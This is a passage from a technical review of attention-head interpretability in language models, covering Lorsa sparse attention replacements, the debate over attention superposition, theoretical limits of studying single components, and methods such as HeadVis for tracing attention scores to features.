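| Separate QK circuits per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Width of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters compared with the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

The team also wanted narrow QK circuits, but the reconstruction became much worse when they were narrower than the original heads. The nearest-neighbour results of Amsel and colleagues would suggest this, since many narrow QK circuits do not add up to a wide one. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* likewise finds that very narrow heads are limited by the low-rank bottleneck. To save parameters, 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each QK circuit. Each group that shares a circuit closely resembles one ordinary head whose value directions switch on and off separately.

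Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when its QK circuits started from random values, 11.2% when they started from the original QK circuits, and 12.4% when they were kept fixed at the original ones. The team concludes that Lorsa learns attention patterns that the original circuits do not contain, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that.

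To measure how understandable Lorsa's heads are, researchers had GPT-4o describe what activates a head and then predict the activations from that description. In 24 comparisons with features from sparse autoencoders of the same size, Lorsa scored higher in 6 and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

Lorsa also recovered most of the head types that earlier researchers had described, usually in narrower versions. Pythia's induction heads split into units for last names, abbreviations and single words. Other units continue number sequences, suppress the copying of a name, or attend to the first token and do little else.

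The team found units for arithmetic in Llama. For "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for last digits from 4 to 6, and one for last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. The overlapping lists in Greenspan and Wynroe's pair task single out an answer in the same way.

To see how many Lorsa heads in Pythia are spread over several original heads, the team counted how many original heads it takes to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output. The count is one for about half the Lorsa heads, two for a quarter, three for an eighth, and more for the rest. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the share spread over several heads as about 25%, which does not agree with these figures.) In one example, two original heads in layer 5 contribute almost equally to a Lorsa head that predicts a repetition of "you".

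### Other explanations for shared work

Neither count shows that the model actually uses these units. Lorsa requires every unit to write a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that a feature that writes many directions, such as copying any repeated token, then has to be split into many units. If two ordinary induction heads each copy every word, Lorsa will produce a shared unit for "you", another for "board" and so on. The two heads in the "you" example are both induction heads, so the unit they share may only reflect that they do some of the same work.

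The results also depend on details of training. Most Lorsa heads never become active. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) traces this partly to the starting weights, because real attention outputs occupy few of the available dimensions. When the weights are initialized within those dimensions, far fewer heads stay inactive and reconstruction improves. Lorsa and sparse autoencoders also tend to err on the same tokens and in similar directions, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

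A related doubt arises with transcoders, which are sparse replacements for feed-forward layers, much as Lorsa is for attention. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports that many transcoder features are essentially the original neurons, so a method built to find new units may partly rediscover the old ones. Similarly, about half of the Lorsa heads each come from a single original head.

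In the small copying model from *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, no head ever puts all its attention on the correct token. Sharpening a single head's attention made that head more accurate when it worked alone, but often lowered the model's overall accuracy when the other heads were active too. The heads also have similar attention patterns on average but quite different ones on individual inputs.

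This shows that the heads depend on one another, which the researchers tentatively take as a sign of superposition. The dependence could also have a simpler explanation. Training adjusts all the heads together, so each may have learned to offset the others' errors, and improving one head alone would leave the others offsetting errors it no longer makes. The two heads in the regression task of He and colleagues depend on each other just as closely, even though they perform only one task.

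Heads can also share work in a way that is easy to understand. Chughtai and colleagues studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads attend to the subject and raise the scores of facts about it, such as Rome and Italy, even when the question is about something else. Others attend to the relation and raise the scores of many countries, whatever the subject is. Italy gets the highest total score because both groups raise it, so no single component needs to determine the answer. They call this the additive motif. Each head's contribution makes sense by itself, so the sharing involves no interference between stored features.

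Heads may also be redundant, like the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues suspect that these backup heads result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network.

Anthropic's researchers named attention superposition in 2023, later doubted their first example of it, and still regard the matter as open. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspected some attention features were spread over several heads, but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They would accept as an example a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear from a few heads together. The "you" unit does not meet this standard, because each of its two heads makes sense alone.

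### Why one component can mislead

Researchers can prove, for a small model, how little a single attention pattern may reveal. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, such as "[()]". To predict a closing bracket, a model must identify the most recent unclosed bracket. The natural solution is to attend to that bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads that appeared to do so.

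Wen and colleagues considered two-layer transformers whose first layer identifies each bracket's type and its depth, meaning the number of brackets open at that point. Their theorem rests on one observation: adding a matched pair such as "()" to the earlier text must not change the prediction. The contributions of the two brackets therefore have to cancel, whichever bracket is asking. If e_open and e_close are the first layer's vectors for a matching pair, and c and c′ are its vectors for any two closing brackets that supply the query, this requires

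(c − c′)ᵀ W_QK (e_open − e_close) = 0

The difference between the attention scores of an open bracket and its matching closing bracket must be the same for every closing bracket used as the query. Under mild assumptions, every model that predicts optimally at all lengths satisfies this condition, and suitable models that satisfy it do predict optimally.

The condition hardly restricts the attention pattern. It holds even if the second layer attends equally to every token, in which case the pattern shows no trace of the brackets. The layer can then use inventory-based counting with subtraction, where each open bracket writes a vector for its type and depth, and its partner writes the negative. For "[()", the two round brackets cancel and only the vector for "[" remains. Layer normalisation restores its length, and a feed-forward network reads off the answer.

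Training produces this variety too. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. All reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not single out the last open bracket. Across 40 random starts, the average squared difference between two models' patterns was 2.20 with position vectors and 2.27 without, while for purely random patterns it would be 2.85. When they fixed the first layer to a particular form, the difference fell to 0.24, so a more constrained model can have a far more predictable pattern.

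Wen and colleagues also proved that we may learn nothing about what a transformer computes by examining one of its weight matrices. Given any two small transformers, we can make a large random transformer approximate either one by choosing which of its weights to set to zero. With high probability, we can do this so that the two resulting versions are identical in any one matrix we pick. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs.

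The results apply to studies of one component in isolation. They do not rule out the approach of Wang and colleagues, who changed heads and measured the effect on the whole model. But that approach tests a head only on the sentences the researchers choose, and heads in current models often behave differently on other text.

### Tracing attention scores to features

Until 2025, most methods for tracing a computation through a language model recorded the attention patterns and then held them fixed. These methods could show that a head had moved information from one token to another, but not why it had attended to the source token. Some recent work, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), still holds the patterns fixed.

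Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. Their method uses a sparse autoencoder to write the residual stream at the query and key positions as a sum of features. If feature a has strength f_a and direction u_a at the query position, and feature b has strength g_b and direction u_b at the key position, then

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (u_aᵀ W_QK u_b) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

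Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows which pairs matter. A second calculation measures how much each head contributes to a connection between features in neighbouring layers.

This method gives a more detailed picture of induction in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The heads responsible attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys, the model predicted common aunt names instead. With "Aunt Mary Sue", two pairs of features contribute independently. One pair matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and the other matches the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name, which is present at both positions. The rank of this interaction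 is therefore at least 2, whereas the two-layer construction for the induction task relied on a single kind of match.

The researchers had to alter 3 to 10% of the model's heads to change its behaviour in this way. They suspect that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

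HeadVis, the 2026 tool from Luger and colleagues, combines these calculations with examples of what a head does across a large body of text. One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure the length of a line. On ordinary text, it also links the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the parts of long words. Its queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each job. Even so, the researchers had to try every year to discover that the head responds to years from 1000 to 1986 but not to later ones.

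Another head attends to the item that does not belong in a list. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attends from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The QK circuit does this by reversing a similarity. In the residual stream, the vectors of a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47.

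In ordinary text, however, the same head can look senseless. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", which the tokens alone could not explain. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, so "a" represented a country that did not match Ivory Coast. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

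Other researchers can now examine heads in the same way. Anthropic's *headvis* repository contains the interface's code, though the company does not maintain it. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, June 2026) announced a public version that covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

These tools explain attention scores better than attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores at every position but cannot automatically find the ones that draw attention away from a token. Luger and colleagues, who studied one pair of tokens at a time, ask how often heads follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B". Shlegeris's solution to the four-string task and Anthropic's cancelling head both follow this rule. Researchers would notice a head that did the same in a language model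 only if they compared its scores across tokens.
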